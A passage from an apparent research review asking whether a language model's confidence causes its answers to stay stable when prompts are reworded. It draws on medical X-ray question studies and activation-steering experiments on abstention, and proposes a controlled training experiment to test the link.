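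It is less clear what the feature represents. *PSF-Med* describes it as responding to formal language and as making the model more inclined to answer "no". The paper on the smaller training run, by the same two researchers, describes it as distinguishing questions about whether a condition is present from questions about ruling it out. The measurements also conflict. For questions of the form "Does this show…?", *PSF-Med* gives an activation of 0 to 50, while the other paper gives 296 for an example about pneumothorax. The effect on flips doesn't depend on which description is right, but the disagreement makes it harder to predict which rewordings will activate the feature.

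Sadanandan and Behzadan also rewrote every question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?", but the flip rate fell only to 12.4%. Greedy decoding gives the same answer when the input is identical, so the rewritten versions of some questions must still have differed, perhaps in how they named the finding.

These experiments show that part of the model's sensitivity comes from an internal response to phrasing, and that weakening this response makes answers more stable. Sadanandan and Behzadan don't report whether weakening the response also changed the model's average margin, and they note that they didn't check the effect on calibration.

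### Causes that confidence and stability might share

Question difficulty is the most obvious common cause of confidence and stability. To separate difficulty from confidence, Kumaran and colleagues asked GPT-4o each question 20 times with the options in different orders and used the share of correct answers as a difficulty score. Confidence from a single run predicted whether the model would decline to answer much better than difficulty did, and difficulty added little to the prediction once they had included confidence ($p=0.053$).

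Repeating the same analysis with flips as the outcome would test whether confidence predicts stability only because it tracks difficulty. The difficulty score would need to be based on other models, because a model with a large margin for the right answer will get the question right under almost any order of the options.

A related possibility is that knowledge of the subject causes stability, but more capable models aren't always more stable. Sadrieh cites an earlier comparison of Llama 2 chat models in which the 70-billion-parameter version scored higher on average than the 7-billion-parameter version, but its scores varied slightly more across prompts (standard deviation 0.156 versus 0.133).

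For questions about images, a model also has to find the relevant evidence. In *PSF-Med*, 8.4% of the model's attention fell on the area marked by radiologists when its answer flipped, compared with 14.2% when it didn't. A model that misses the evidence might be both unsure and sensitive to wording. The sample had only 200 images, and attention is an imperfect guide to what a model relies on.

A model's answers can also be stable because it ignores the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced each X-ray with a blank image and counted how often the answer stayed the same.

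| | Flip rate with the real image | Same answer with a blank image |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% |

MedGemma-27B changed its answers least often when prompts were reworded, but removing the image also affected it least. A strong expectation based on the question alone could make a model confident and stable without helping it read X-rays. The pattern isn't uniform, since CheXagent changed its answers most often but still relied on the image less than MedGemma-4B did.

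An incomplete prompt can lower confidence and stability together. One template that Sadrieh removed from his data read "What is this question asking for? Where is the Eiffel Tower?", and the correct reply was "other location". The prompt doesn't list the allowed labels, so the model might divide its probability between "a location", "a place" and "a city", and a small change of wording could make any of them the most likely answer. The missing list would then cause both the low confidence and the changing answer, and adding it might fix both.

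Worked examples in the prompt can supply this kind of information, which may be why they reduced PSS in Zhuo and colleagues' study. The examples could have increased the margins by making the task clearer. They could also have made the shifts smaller, because more of the prompt stayed the same. If two 60-token prompts differ in 20 tokens, a third of the text differs, but adding 300 tokens of identical examples to both reduces that to about 6%. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* found that worked examples stabilised how models combine the words of a prompt, which is consistent with smaller shifts but doesn't rule out larger margins.

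One could separate these effects by adding equally long examples from an unrelated task. They would make the two prompts more alike without explaining the task. If flips became as rare as with relevant examples, clearer instructions would not be the reason for the drop.

### Steering a model's confidence

Kumaran and colleagues come closest to manipulating confidence itself, but they studied whether models declined to answer. They gave models factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain, although every question had a correct answer.

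They changed the confidence of Gemma 3 27B by activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state while the model runs. To find the list, they took 25 questions on which the model's best answer was far ahead of the abstention option and 25 on which it wasn't, and subtracted the average hidden state of the second group from that of the first. Adding this difference should raise the model's confidence, and subtracting it should lower the model's confidence.

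On 500 other questions, the model abstained 66.5% of the time when steered most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. Kumaran and colleagues estimated that 67% of the effect came from moving probability between the abstention option and the real answers, or 71% after adjusting for difficulty. They attributed another 26% to a change in how readily the model abstains at a given level of confidence.

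Part of that result is built into the measurement. Under greedy decoding, the model abstains exactly when the abstention option has the highest probability. If we know how far abstention was ahead of or behind the best other option before steering, and how much steering changed that gap, we know whether the model abstains. We should therefore expect the change in the gap to account for most of the effect.

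The experiment also doesn't show how steering affects the choice between the real answers. Suppose the four real answers have logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0, and abstention has 2.5. The model abstains, and the probability of its best real answer is 30%. If steering adds 1 to all four real answers, that probability rises to 45% and the model chooses the answer. But its lead over the next real answer is still 1, so a rewording could make the model switch to that one just as easily as before. Kumaran and colleagues measured the probability of the best real answer, not its lead over the second-best one, and they didn't test whether steering made answers more stable under paraphrase.

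In another part of the study, GPT-4o preferred the same one of the four answers with and without the option to abstain on 82% of questions, even though the instructions also differed. Its probabilities for those answers changed less on questions it went on to answer than on those it declined. This is suggestive evidence of another correlation between confidence and stability, under a larger prompt change than a paraphrase.

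The decision to abstain was very sensitive to wording. In a later test, Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. With the instructions written for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on about a third at higher thresholds. They then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instructions. With a threshold of 100%, 13 of the paraphrases made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time, including one that made it abstain every time. A behaviour can therefore change with the wording even if confidence drives it.

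### A decisive experiment

A decisive experiment would change only the margin, on items of equal difficulty, and then count flips on paraphrases that were not used to make the change. The change has to be made under one wording, so that the experiment can test whether it carries over to the others. Adding 2 to the logit of answer A under every wording would prevent many flips away from A, but that would follow from the addition alone and would not show that confidence causes stability.

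To test whether confidence causes stability, researchers could pair 1,000 multiple-choice questions by subject, by the model's current margin, and by how many other models answer them correctly. They would choose one question from each pair at random and briefly train the model on the original wording of the chosen questions, using its own current answer as the target, whether right or wrong. Training would stop when the margin had grown by 2 logits. Using the model's own answers avoids teaching it new facts, and shuffling the options avoids teaching it to prefer a particular letter.

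The next step is to give the model ten new paraphrases of each of the 1,000 questions. For each question, we record the margin, how far the logits move between paraphrases, and whether the answer differs from the answer to the original wording. The table shows what the simple flip formula predicts for a two-option question with an initial margin of 1.5 and a typical shift of 2. Confidence is for the original wording, and the flip chance is for one new paraphrase.

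| What changes | Confidence | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% | 23% |
| All logits double | 95% | 23% |
| The lead grows by 2 under the original wording only | 97% | 23% |
| The lead grows by 2 under every wording | 97% | 4% |
| The typical shift halves | 82% | 7% |

The new paraphrases are needed to tell the third and fourth rows apart, because confidence on the original wording rises from 82% to 97% in both. If the margin grows only on that wording, the model has merely learned to be confident about one piece of text. If the margin also grows on the new paraphrases, and flips become rarer while the shifts stay the same, the larger margin has made the answer more stable.

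With 500 questions in each group and one new paraphrase per question, a fall in the flip rate from 23% to 15% would be more than three standard errors, so the experiment could detect a much smaller effect than the formula predicts. Researchers should also run the experiment in reverse, training the model towards its second choice enough to shrink the first choice's lead but not enough to change the answer. If confidence causes stability, flips should then become more common.

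Some of the untrained questions already have a margin of 3.5, and they could be compared with questions of similar difficulty that training has raised to the same margin. If the untrained questions flipped 1% of the time and the trained ones 4%, the naturally confident answers would have some extra source of stability, such as smaller shifts on familiar questions. If both groups flipped equally often, the margin would be enough to explain the difference between confident and doubtful answers.
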